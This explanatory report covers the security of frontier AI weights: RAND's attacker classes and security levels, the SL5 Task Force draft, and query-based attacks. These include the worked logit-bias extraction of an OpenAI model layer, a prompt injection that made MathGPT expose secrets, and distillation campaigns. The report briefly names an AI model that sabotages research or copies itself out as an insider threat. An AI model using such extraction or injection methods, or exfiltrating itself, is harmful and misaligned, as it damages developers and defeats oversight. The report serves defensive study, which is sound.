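OWASP's AI Exchange is not limited to ten entries. The guide includes a chapter on privacy and descriptions of tools for testing generative AI, and a PDF edition has more than 140 pages. In an earlier draft, OWASP described the material as input for both of its top-ten lists, the EU AI Act and two international standards.

The Exchange sorts threats by where the attack happens, so it can separate three kinds of model theft that the lists either combine or omit. An attacker can take the parameters from a running system, steal the model from the development environment, or reconstruct the model by using it. The 2025 examples from the language-model list fall mainly under theft through use. The repository break-in, which OWASP dropped from that list, falls under the Exchange's category for theft from a running system or from the development environment, depending on where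 the repository is.

The development environment deserves separate treatment because the weights exist there before any customer can send a query, so a company that protected only its public service would miss this stage. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* counts both the engineering environment and the supply chain as places to attack. It explains that data science adds elements to the engineering environment that give attackers new ways in. Teams collect, store and prepare large amounts of data and build models from it, and all of this needs protection against leaks and tampering.

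Sorting thefts by place works less well when the thief is an employee. A disgruntled engineer with legitimate access could copy the weights from a production server or from the training environment, and the two thefts would fall under different parts of the Exchange, neither of which is specifically about insiders.

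## How the weight-theft catalogs are built

By 2024, several AI companies had published policies that tied the security they promised to their models' capabilities, often by naming the kind of attacker a model should be safe from. RAND found that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and it created its catalog to supply a rough blueprint.

Its researchers defined classes of attacker, listed the attack vectors, estimated which attackers could use each one, and then assigned countermeasures to five security levels.

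### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) because they describe the resources behind a single operation. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacking |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Opportunistic hacking by professionals |
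| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Organised cybercrime, industrial espionage, theft by a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

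OC3 is the most mixed class. An insider has much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but may already have access to systems that the syndicate would have to break into. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

### Choosing the vectors

RAND collected possible attack vectors from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, though its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at one. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six experts from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats.

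For each suggestion, the researchers looked for a case in which someone had used the attack successfully on a real digital system. They admitted a vector if it met any one of three conditions:

- They found evidence of such a case.
- Most of the experts who commented on the vector considered it nascent but likely.
- Several experts testified that such cases existed, but the evidence was not public.

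The last condition lets in methods that only a few intelligence services use, but it also means readers can't check the evidence. Where the researchers had no direct evidence, they gave an analogous case.

Even the direct evidence is mostly about the theft of things other than weights. For example, under the vector for less secure copies of sensitive data, RAND described a stolen laptop that held personal data on 17.5 million American veterans and serving military personnel, and an unencrypted USB device with Heathrow Airport's security plans that an employee dropped in the street. Weights are also files, so a forgotten copy is a reasonable worry. But an employee is unlikely to lose several terabytes of weights this way, and the cases don't show how often developers leave such copies around.

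The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, which RAND introduced mainly to make the list easier to read.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the company hasn't patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in an encryption algorithm |
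| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Distilling a model |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that a computer gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | Planting a portable device |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor that has access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

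### Attacks through queries, and attacks left out

Only two of the 38 vectors, model extraction and model distillation, work through queries alone. Model extraction, RAND's name for weight recovery, is possible in theory because each answer carries some information about the weights that produced it. The experts' views of its plausibility ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND notes that distillation avoids the difficulty of recovering a vast number of individual weights, because it only mimics the model's behaviour.

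Prompt-triggered code execution also starts with a query, but the attacker uses the model to get into the computer system around it. One of RAND's examples is MathGPT, an application that used the language model GPT-3 to convert users' questions into Python code. An attacker wrote prompts that made GPT-3 generate harmful code, which exposed the application's environment variables, settings that often contain secret keys.

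RAND's catalog includes prompt injection that makes a system run code, because this can bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND left out other prompt injection because it is less likely to be part of a theft. For example, an instruction that makes a chatbot insult its user doesn't bring an attacker closer to the weights.

It left out training data poisoning for the same reason. Poisoning changes what a model learns, which harms its integrity, whereas RAND was concerned with keeping the weights confidential. It did acknowledge that manipulating a model could be a step in a theft if the company uses that model for security, such as to recognise malicious traffic on its network.

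An attacker can also combine queries with a break-in. RAND gives the example of a thief who uses an employee's stolen credentials to reset the counters that limit a customer's API use, and can then make enough queries to distil the model. Some vectors aimed at the developer's systems and staff can therefore help an attacker who never accesses the weight files.

### From a score to a security level

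RAND next estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success against a single target. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 3 means 40 to 60 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent.

To count as a success, an attack has to bring the thief closer to the weights, but the thief may still need other attacks to get them. The target is an average technology company with only widely available security. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

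The scores separate strong attackers from weak ones even within a category. An amateur scores 3 for exploiting a software flaw that already has a patch. RAND treats large-scale access to zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, as a separate vector. Amateurs and lone professionals score 1 on that vector, OC3 attackers score 2 and OC4 attackers score 4. A catalog with a single entry for software flaws would hide this difference and the reason to defend against the two attacks at different levels.

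The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. SL3, for example, is the security that can likely stop an OC3 operation. RAND's starting rule was to put a countermeasure in the lowest level at which the matching class of attacker scores above 1. If *s*ₖ is a vector's score for class *k*, its countermeasures first appear at level

*L* = min{*k* : *s*ₖ > 1}.

Distillation shows how the procedure works. RAND gives two examples of it: a Microsoft tool called Counterfit, which can replicate a model's behaviour by interacting with it, and a study that did the same to models offered through public interfaces. Neither is a theft by a real attacker, so although RAND doesn't record which condition each vector met, distillation probably qualified as nascent but likely, the condition that RAND associates with several of its AI-specific vectors.

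Distillation scores 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5. The first score above 1 is at OC3, so *L* = 3. SL3 is also where RAND introduces a limit on the number of inferences that anyone can make with the same credentials. RAND classes this limit as "oracle protection", where an oracle is a system that an attacker can query repeatedly, and lists no such protection at SL1 or SL2. Model extraction scores 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so *L* = 4, and RAND adds another oracle protection, called output reconstruction, at SL4.

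Applying the rule to all 38 rows of scores puts 10 vectors at SL1, 5 at SL2, 14 at SL3, 8 at SL4 and 1, military takeover, at SL5. A developer moving from SL2 to SL3 therefore has to deal with 29 vectors instead of 15. The 14 additions include bribery, extortion, eavesdropping, direct physical access to sensitive systems, and distillation.

RAND identifies eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and highlights them because companies may have overlooked them. Its table of scores has nine such vectors, or eight without military takeover, which scores 1 even at OC4.

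The rule doesn't fully determine the benchmarks, RAND's lists of minimum measures for each level. Prompt-triggered code execution scores 2 for amateurs, so under the rule its countermeasures should start at SL1, but the first measures to make models resist malicious prompts appear at SL2. There, the developer trains the model on hostile examples and adds a secret prefix to each user's prompt. RAND says it adjusted the levels in repeated consultations with experts to account for how measures work together and the need for several layers of defence.

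### What SL3 and SL4 add

SL1 and SL2 are mainly good general security, and most of the measures designed specifically for frontier weights come at higher levels. At SL2, for instance, the developer stores the weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit, and tracks every copy. RAND warns that SL2 doesn't account for insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 |
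|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central and restricted, on dedicated devices | Isolated, with hardware limits on the output rate |
| Interfaces to the weights | Software that makes copying harder | Specialised hardware for all external interfaces |
| Queries | Detection of malicious inputs; limits on inferences per set of credentials | Detection of malicious outputs; output reconstruction |
| Staff | An insider threat programme; approval by several people for sensitive actions | An advanced programme; occasional integrity tests |
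| Testing | An elite outside team, with access to designs and code | Automated and manual attempts to take the weights out |
| Independent security layers | Two | Four |

Most people who work with the weights don't need to read them freely. A researcher may need to run or fine-tune a model, but not to download the file. At SL3, authorised users therefore work through hardened interfaces that offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible. This also helps against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, because the account no longer gives permission to copy the weights.

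At SL4, RAND stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know of many undisclosed flaws. It requires hardware to enforce the limit on output. The limit works because the weights are larger than the model's normal answers. If the weights have size *W* and the system can send out at most *r* per day, a thief needs at least *W*/*r* days to get them all out through that channel.

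This limit gives less protection when the service is busier. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, each of 4 kilobytes. The system must send out 4 gigabytes a day, and at that rate a one-terabyte file would take 250 days to leave. With a billion answers a day, the system must send out 4 terabytes, and the same file could leave in six hours. RAND reports a heated debate over such limits. Some experts considered them extremely useful and possible without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm it. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of service in mind.

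Limits on output rate don't replace limits on queries, because someone distilling a model collects ordinary answers, which the output limit has to allow.

Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while processing it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

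SL3 and SL4 also extend well beyond the computers that hold the weights. At SL3, RAND wants the whole supply chain monitored and secured, including the air conditioners. Its appendix describes how attackers got into the network of the retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. SL4 adds the vetting of investors and other people in positions of influence.

Experts agreed less as the security levels rose. They largely accepted the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

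SL5 calls for eight independent layers and a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### How much the scores can bear

The scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore "a conceptual 'center of mass'" of opinion, adjusted over several rounds of feedback and in workshops. RAND also set aside opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't do something it had already done.

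Experts agreed most about ordinary digital attacks. They agreed less about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and about attackers at OC4 and OC5. Most said they were very uncertain about the AI-specific vectors. RAND marked all five of these vectors as liable to change very rapidly, so the scores for distillation and extraction are especially likely to be out of date.

The threshold also favors the defender, because RAND calls a vector with a score of 1 "likely infeasible" even though that score covers any chance of success up to 20 percent. If an attack had a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND notes this effect and estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

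Each score also covers a single vector, whereas a real theft usually combines several. If a thief needed three steps and each had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack would succeed only 12.5 percent of the time. But an attacker who fails at one step may find another route. RAND acknowledged that the scores don't capture an attacker's skill in combining vectors, and relied on the experts to allow for it when they discussed the security levels.

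This may also explain why amateurs score 3 for social engineering even though the imagined target already has SL1 security, which should be enough to stop them. An amateur who tricks an employee into revealing a password has succeeded by RAND's definition, but may still get no further.

RAND expected its assessments, if anything, to underestimate the threat, because the experts do not know every attack vector and many attacks by states never become public. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A developer would find its weights much harder to protect from its own government if that government were prepared to use force or legal power against it.

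### From weights to know-how

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the method to the theft of techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Weights can stay in a few guarded places, but an insight may exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads at once, and some insights are short enough to pass on in conversation.

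The study lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories. To qualify, a vector had to pass a test with five parts:

- It directly helps an attacker to get at or learn an insight.
- It is feasible.
- It needs security measures that other vectors don't.
- It differs from the vectors in the 2024 catalog, or needs changes to suit insights.
- Security professionals can tell it apart from the others.

The AI-specific category still has five vectors, but the other eight changed in size. The first four, which cover ordinary digital attacks, shrank from 15 vectors to ten. The three for physical access, human intelligence, and access to data or networks grew from 15 to 25. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six vectors as new:

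- looking over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside
- surveillance from inside
- drawing insights out of people in conversation
- risks from former employees
- poisoned training data that makes a model collect or send out insights

The last of these involves data poisoning, which RAND left out in 2024 because it seldom helps a thief reach the weights. Including it here is consistent with that decision because the poisoned model carries out part of the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also added leaks through coding assistants. An assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might show an employee a technique that the company had tried to keep within another team.

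Model extraction is still on the list, but distillation no longer has its own entry. The change of target may explain this, since imitating a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal the methods its developer used. But the study also mentions distillation from reasoning models among the innovations behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's success, so its absence from the list doesn't mean the researchers considered it unimportant.

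The new scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. According to the main description of the method, they rated each vector as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score could therefore mean that many experts considered an attack feasible, even if it wouldn't usually succeed. If every expert gave an attack a 50 percent chance of success and called that feasible, it would score 3 under the 2024 definition but could score 5 under the new one.

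The experts were most worried about human intelligence, including employees who reveal secrets by accident at conferences or in casual conversation. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Limits on output rate would do little against most of these leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore built their security levels around compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Their levels add to RAND's levels for weights, because anyone who obtains the weights can learn some of the techniques from them.

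### The SL5 Task Force's threat model

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, starts from the top level of RAND's scale, SL5. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although this doesn't imply that either endorses the whole document.

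The draft takes RAND's OC5 as its main adversary but aims to protect more than weights. Its list of assets includes research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model; the model's inputs, which an attacker could use to poison it; and its outputs, which an attacker could use to distil or reverse engineer it. Thiergart and colleagues also want to keep these assets intact and available, whereas RAND focused mainly on keeping the weights secret.

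The draft lists only six broad kinds of attack: insider threats, supply chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side-channel attacks and adversarial inputs. It is therefore a much less detailed catalog than RAND's. Distillation isn't among the six, even though it is one of the reasons for protecting outputs.

The draft is mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model at that point to be worth more for internal research than as a service to customers, so they want the SL5 network to have no connection to outside networks. The public couldn't query a model inside it, which would make distillation through a customer account impossible, though someone inside could still collect the outputs.

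Within this network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and cryptographically signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Any larger transfer, even a legitimate one, has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

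The draft also adds an attacker outside RAND's five classes: an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider. They expect defences against states to cover much of the risk and have left measures specifically against misaligned models to later editions.

Several parts of the plan depend on things developers can't yet buy or do for themselves. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that makers of commercial chips don't try to protect against physical attacks. The researchers also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a determined state, or would need the government's help.

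## What an attacker can take by querying a model

An attacker with only a customer account can try to recover a model's weights or train another model to imitate it. Researchers have used queries to recover all the weights of some small models and one layer of each of two OpenAI language models. To reach a language model's inner layers, they have needed access that customers don't have. Imitation, known as distillation, doesn't require that access, and American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of using it on a large scale.

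### Solving for the weights of a small model

Weight recovery is easiest to follow in a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an email is spam. The model multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

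An attacker who sees the exact probability can undo the conversion, because ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*. The attacker chose *x*, so each answer gives a linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, the *d* weights and the bias. It takes *d* + 1 such equations to find them all. With two inputs, for example, three queries are enough:

| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Result |
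|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

Each query has to give the attacker new information. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the third equation would have repeated what the first two showed and left *w*₂ unknown. Exact recovery also requires precise probabilities. If the service rounded them to two decimal places, the attacker would get only approximate weights, about 1.95 and −0.98.

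In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several datasets and recovered each one from *d* + 1 predictions, where *d* is the number of input features. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends only on the number of weights, so training a model on more data doesn't make it harder to copy. They also attacked models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, but they had trained those models in their own accounts.

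The same approach was less exact on a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights and biases. Its equations aren't linear, so the researchers had to search for values that fitted the answers, and such a search can stop at values that fit imperfectly. The copy agreed with the target on 98.7 percent of the test data with one query per unknown, and on 99.96 percent with five. When models returned only a label, without probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries but still matched their targets on more than 99 percent of possible inputs.

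A close match in outputs doesn't prove that the attacker has found the original weights. In another experiment, the group copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknowns by solving 41,216 equations. The copy's probabilities were very close to the original's, even though many different sets of weights would satisfy so few equations.

### One layer of a commercial language model

These methods don't carry over to large language models. The attacker can send only tokens, so they can't change an input by a tiny amount and see how the output changes. The models are also far larger, with more complicated layers, and their APIs return less precise numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started at the other end of the model, with the last layer.

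Before a language model chooses its next token, it reduces the whole prompt to a list of *h* numbers, *g*, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies *g* by a weight matrix, *W*, to produce the logits, *z* = *Wg*, one for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, *h* is 8,192 and *l* is 32,000.

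This difference in size lets an attacker work out the layer from the model's answers. For example, a model might have three tokens, a hidden width of 1, and *W* = (1, 2, −1). If *g* = 2, the logits are (2, 4, −2), and if *g* = −3, they are (−3, −6, 3). Every possible answer is a multiple of (1, 2, −1), so all the answers lie on one line in three-dimensional space. From two answers, the attacker can see that the hidden width is 1 and knows *W* except for its scale. The scale is unknown because doubling *W* and halving *g* would give the same logits.

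In a real model, the line becomes an *h*-dimensional subspace. The attacker sends more than *h* random prompts and collects the logits in a matrix, *Q*. A singular value decomposition, *Q* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, splits *Q* into independent directions and assigns each a strength. In exact arithmetic, only *h* of these strengths would differ from zero. Rounding errors make the others small but nonzero, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. On Pythia 1.4B, a model with public weights, the drop came almost exactly at the true width of 2,048.

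The same calculation recovers the layer up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*, because the first *h* columns of *U*Σ equal *WG*. *G* corresponds to the unknown scale in the small example. An attacker can't determine *G* from the logits, because (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*g*) = *Wg*.

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to steer the output. If an attacker adds a large bias, *B*, to four tokens, those four and the model's own first choice become the top five. Subtracting *B* from the difference between a biased token's logprob and the first choice's gives the difference between their original logits. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000, four tokens at a time, takes 25,000 queries per prompt, but finding the hidden width, *h*, requires logits for only slightly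 more than *h* tokens.

OpenAI gave permission for the attack on five of its models and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

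The recovered layers of ada and babbage nearly matched the real ones after the researchers allowed for *G*. To protect the weights, the researchers didn't recover the layer for the other three models. They also deleted the data they had collected.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries. They preferred to see the leak as a feature, since customers could use it to check whether a provider had changed a model without telling them.

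OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other defences, stopping customers from combining biases with logprobs, which would raise the cost about tenfold. Even when logprobs are hidden, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, then work out its logit from the bias required. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when logprobs were available.

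Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that by autumn 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider still offering logprobs, and only for a handful of models. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits slightly to disguise the hidden width, which the attacker needs in order to recover the layer. It is hard to know how well such defences work in practice. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of language models offered as a service and found that researchers had tested defences on commercial services less than half as often as attacks.

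### Attempts to go further

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer, because the layers before it aren't linear. Later work has made progress on two parts of the problem but hasn't combined them into an attack on a whole model.

One is the unknown matrix *G*. Most language models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer, so every possible *g* lies on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. With enough answers, an attacker can work out the ellipse's shape and so learn how the layer stretches and rotates, which removes most of the uncertainty. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with one million weights and a hidden width of 64.

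The method quickly becomes expensive for larger models because the number of queries it needs grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden width. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a model the size of Llama 3 70B. Fitting the ellipse for a 70-billion-weight model would then take thousands of years on 64 processors, though the researchers offer this extrapolation only for intuition. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) also describes the cost as high in practice but growing only polynomially, much slower than the exponential growth that makes modern encryption hard to break.

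Even a perfect copy of the last layer would be a small part of the model. Llama 3 70B has a hidden width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256, so its last layer contains about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5 percent of the total.

The other part of the problem is recovering the inner layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) studies feed-forward blocks, which recur throughout a language model and hold a large share of its weights. In the type studied, each hidden unit multiplies the results of two learned calculations, and earlier extraction methods did not work on this design.

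Their attack measures how the block's output curves when the input changes slightly, and uses this to find the directions of some weights. It then compares the outputs for *x* and −*x* to separate the remaining quantities, including signs. On blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models running at high precision, the typical reconstruction error was well under 1 percent. In four tests at lower precision, it was between 0.3 and 4.6 percent, and none of these reconstructions reproduced every stored weight.

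Shi and Fu directly fed chosen numbers into an isolated block and read its output. A customer can do neither, because the customer's text passes through earlier layers before it reaches the block, and later layers transform the block's output before the customer sees anything. Shi and Fu describe recovering an inner block's output from the model's final answers as an unsolved problem.

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) describes an attack on small image classifiers that needed the same access. The attack recovered most of the directions of one block's first-layer weights with 8,193 queries. Rounding the outputs or adding noise weakened it, but using larger or smaller changes to the input restored most of its accuracy. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker could get this access if a company runs parts of a model as separate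 services. Such a company needs to protect the connections between the parts as well as the public API.

Theorists have also begun to study attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines when an attacker could recover the mechanism's weights from a model's outputs, but its simplified setting has no immediate implications for commercial models.

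### How much text a terabyte would take

A simple count gives the least amount of text that could contain a complete set of weights. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000, roughly the size of GPT-4's, carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. If the weights fill one terabyte and have no shorter description, an attacker who sees only text needs at least

8 × 10¹² / 16.6 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹ output tokens,

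or about 480 billion.

This would be an enormous amount of traffic, but the volume alone doesn't make the attack uneconomic. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of the running cost RAND cited in 2024, generating the text would cost about $2.4 million, far less than training a frontier model.

In practice, the attacker would probably need many more tokens, because a token reveals 16.6 bits only if the attacker has no idea which of the 100,000 possible tokens it will be. When a model completes "The capital of France is", the attacker learns almost nothing because the answer is easy to guess. Services also often pick tokens partly at random, and this randomness carries no information about the weights. If each token revealed one bit about the weights, the attacker would need 8 trillion tokens.

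Other omitted factors help the attacker. An API that returns logprobs reveals more per query. Carlini and colleagues achieved a precision of up to 23 bits per logit, at which a query that reveals four logits yields up to 92 bits, although the attacker could calculate many of these bits from the others. The attacker may also need less than a terabyte. If the weights use 16 bits each and the attacker accepts 4-bit versions, the minimum falls to 120 billion tokens. It falls further if the developer built the model from one with public weights, since the attacker would have to learn only the differences.

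The count also measures only how much information the attacker must collect, not whether anyone could do the hardest part, which is calculating the weights from it.

This helps explain why RAND's experts judged model extraction anything from very easy to obviously infeasible. The term covers recovering some weights as well as all of them, so the experts may have had different attacks in mind. Carlini and colleagues showed that one layer could be recovered cheaply from APIs that offered logprobs and logit biases. Their work appeared in March 2024, shortly before RAND's catalog, so some of the experts may not have known of it when they gave their views.

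Experiments in 2026 have since shown that the mathematics of the inner blocks isn't enough to protect them. But none of the studies described here recovered a complete large language model through a public API, though no proof rules this out. RAND gave extraction the lowest score for its three weakest classes of attacker. That score still seems reasonable for a complete set of weights, but it looks too low for partial recovery from an API like OpenAI's in early 2024, where a few dollars of queries were enough to recover a layer of ada.

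### What distillation transfers

Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation already does. Someone distilling a model usually starts with another model that already handles language well, and uses the target's answers to improve it at particular tasks. The terabyte minimum doesn't apply here because the examples needed to improve an existing model can contain far less information than a full description of the target.

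An attacker's simplest method is to train a new model on the target's answers. For difficult problems, the target's reasoning is more valuable, because an answer alone doesn't show the new model how to reach it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. An attacker can use these grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favors those that score well. The new model can then learn from answers that Claude didn't write. Claude could also generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for this kind of training.

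An imitation model gains only what is in the answers collected from the target model, so one trained on answers about programming may gain little in biology. If the developer improves the target, the imitator has to collect new answers to keep up.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. This is plausible because some safeguards are separate programs that monitor the model, and an imitator has no reason to include refusals in the training data. But Anthropic published no tests of distilled models to support the claim.

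A high score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, can make an imitation look closer to the original than it is. Hasan and Vassilev replaced one block of each image classifier with their reconstruction. The altered classifiers were within 1.24 percentage points of the originals in accuracy, but could disagree with them on nearly 8 percent of the images. Presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similarly limited claim about language models in an April 2026 White House memo on distillation. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, he warned that foreign companies could release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

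A theoretical result suggests that imitation could go further. Imagine a table of a model's logprobs, with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible continuation. In the language models that researchers have examined, a small part of this table approximately determines the rest. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property by querying it. The algorithm learns the model's behaviour without needing to find its weights. However, it needs logits, which most providers no longer reveal, so the proof doesn't directly apply to someone who collects ordinary text.

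Anthropic attributes the rapid progress of its Chinese competitors "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. Its evidence is the number and content of the queries, which show what the competitors wanted but not how much they gained. The most direct way to measure how much capability a model gains from distillation would be to train the same starting model with and without the target's answers and compare the results.

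### The campaigns alleged in 2025 and 2026

The public dispute began with R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon afterwards, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute called R1 the result of the first highly publicised distillation attack. He noted that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve the model. This is weak evidence for the accusation, because external data could come from many places.

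FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says OpenAI made its case in a memo to the same committee on February 12, 2026, which it also released publicly. According to a Reuters report in The News that quotes the memo, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also claimed to know that employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment.

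On February 23, Anthropic published more detailed accusations, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless versions of politically sensitive answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |
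| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

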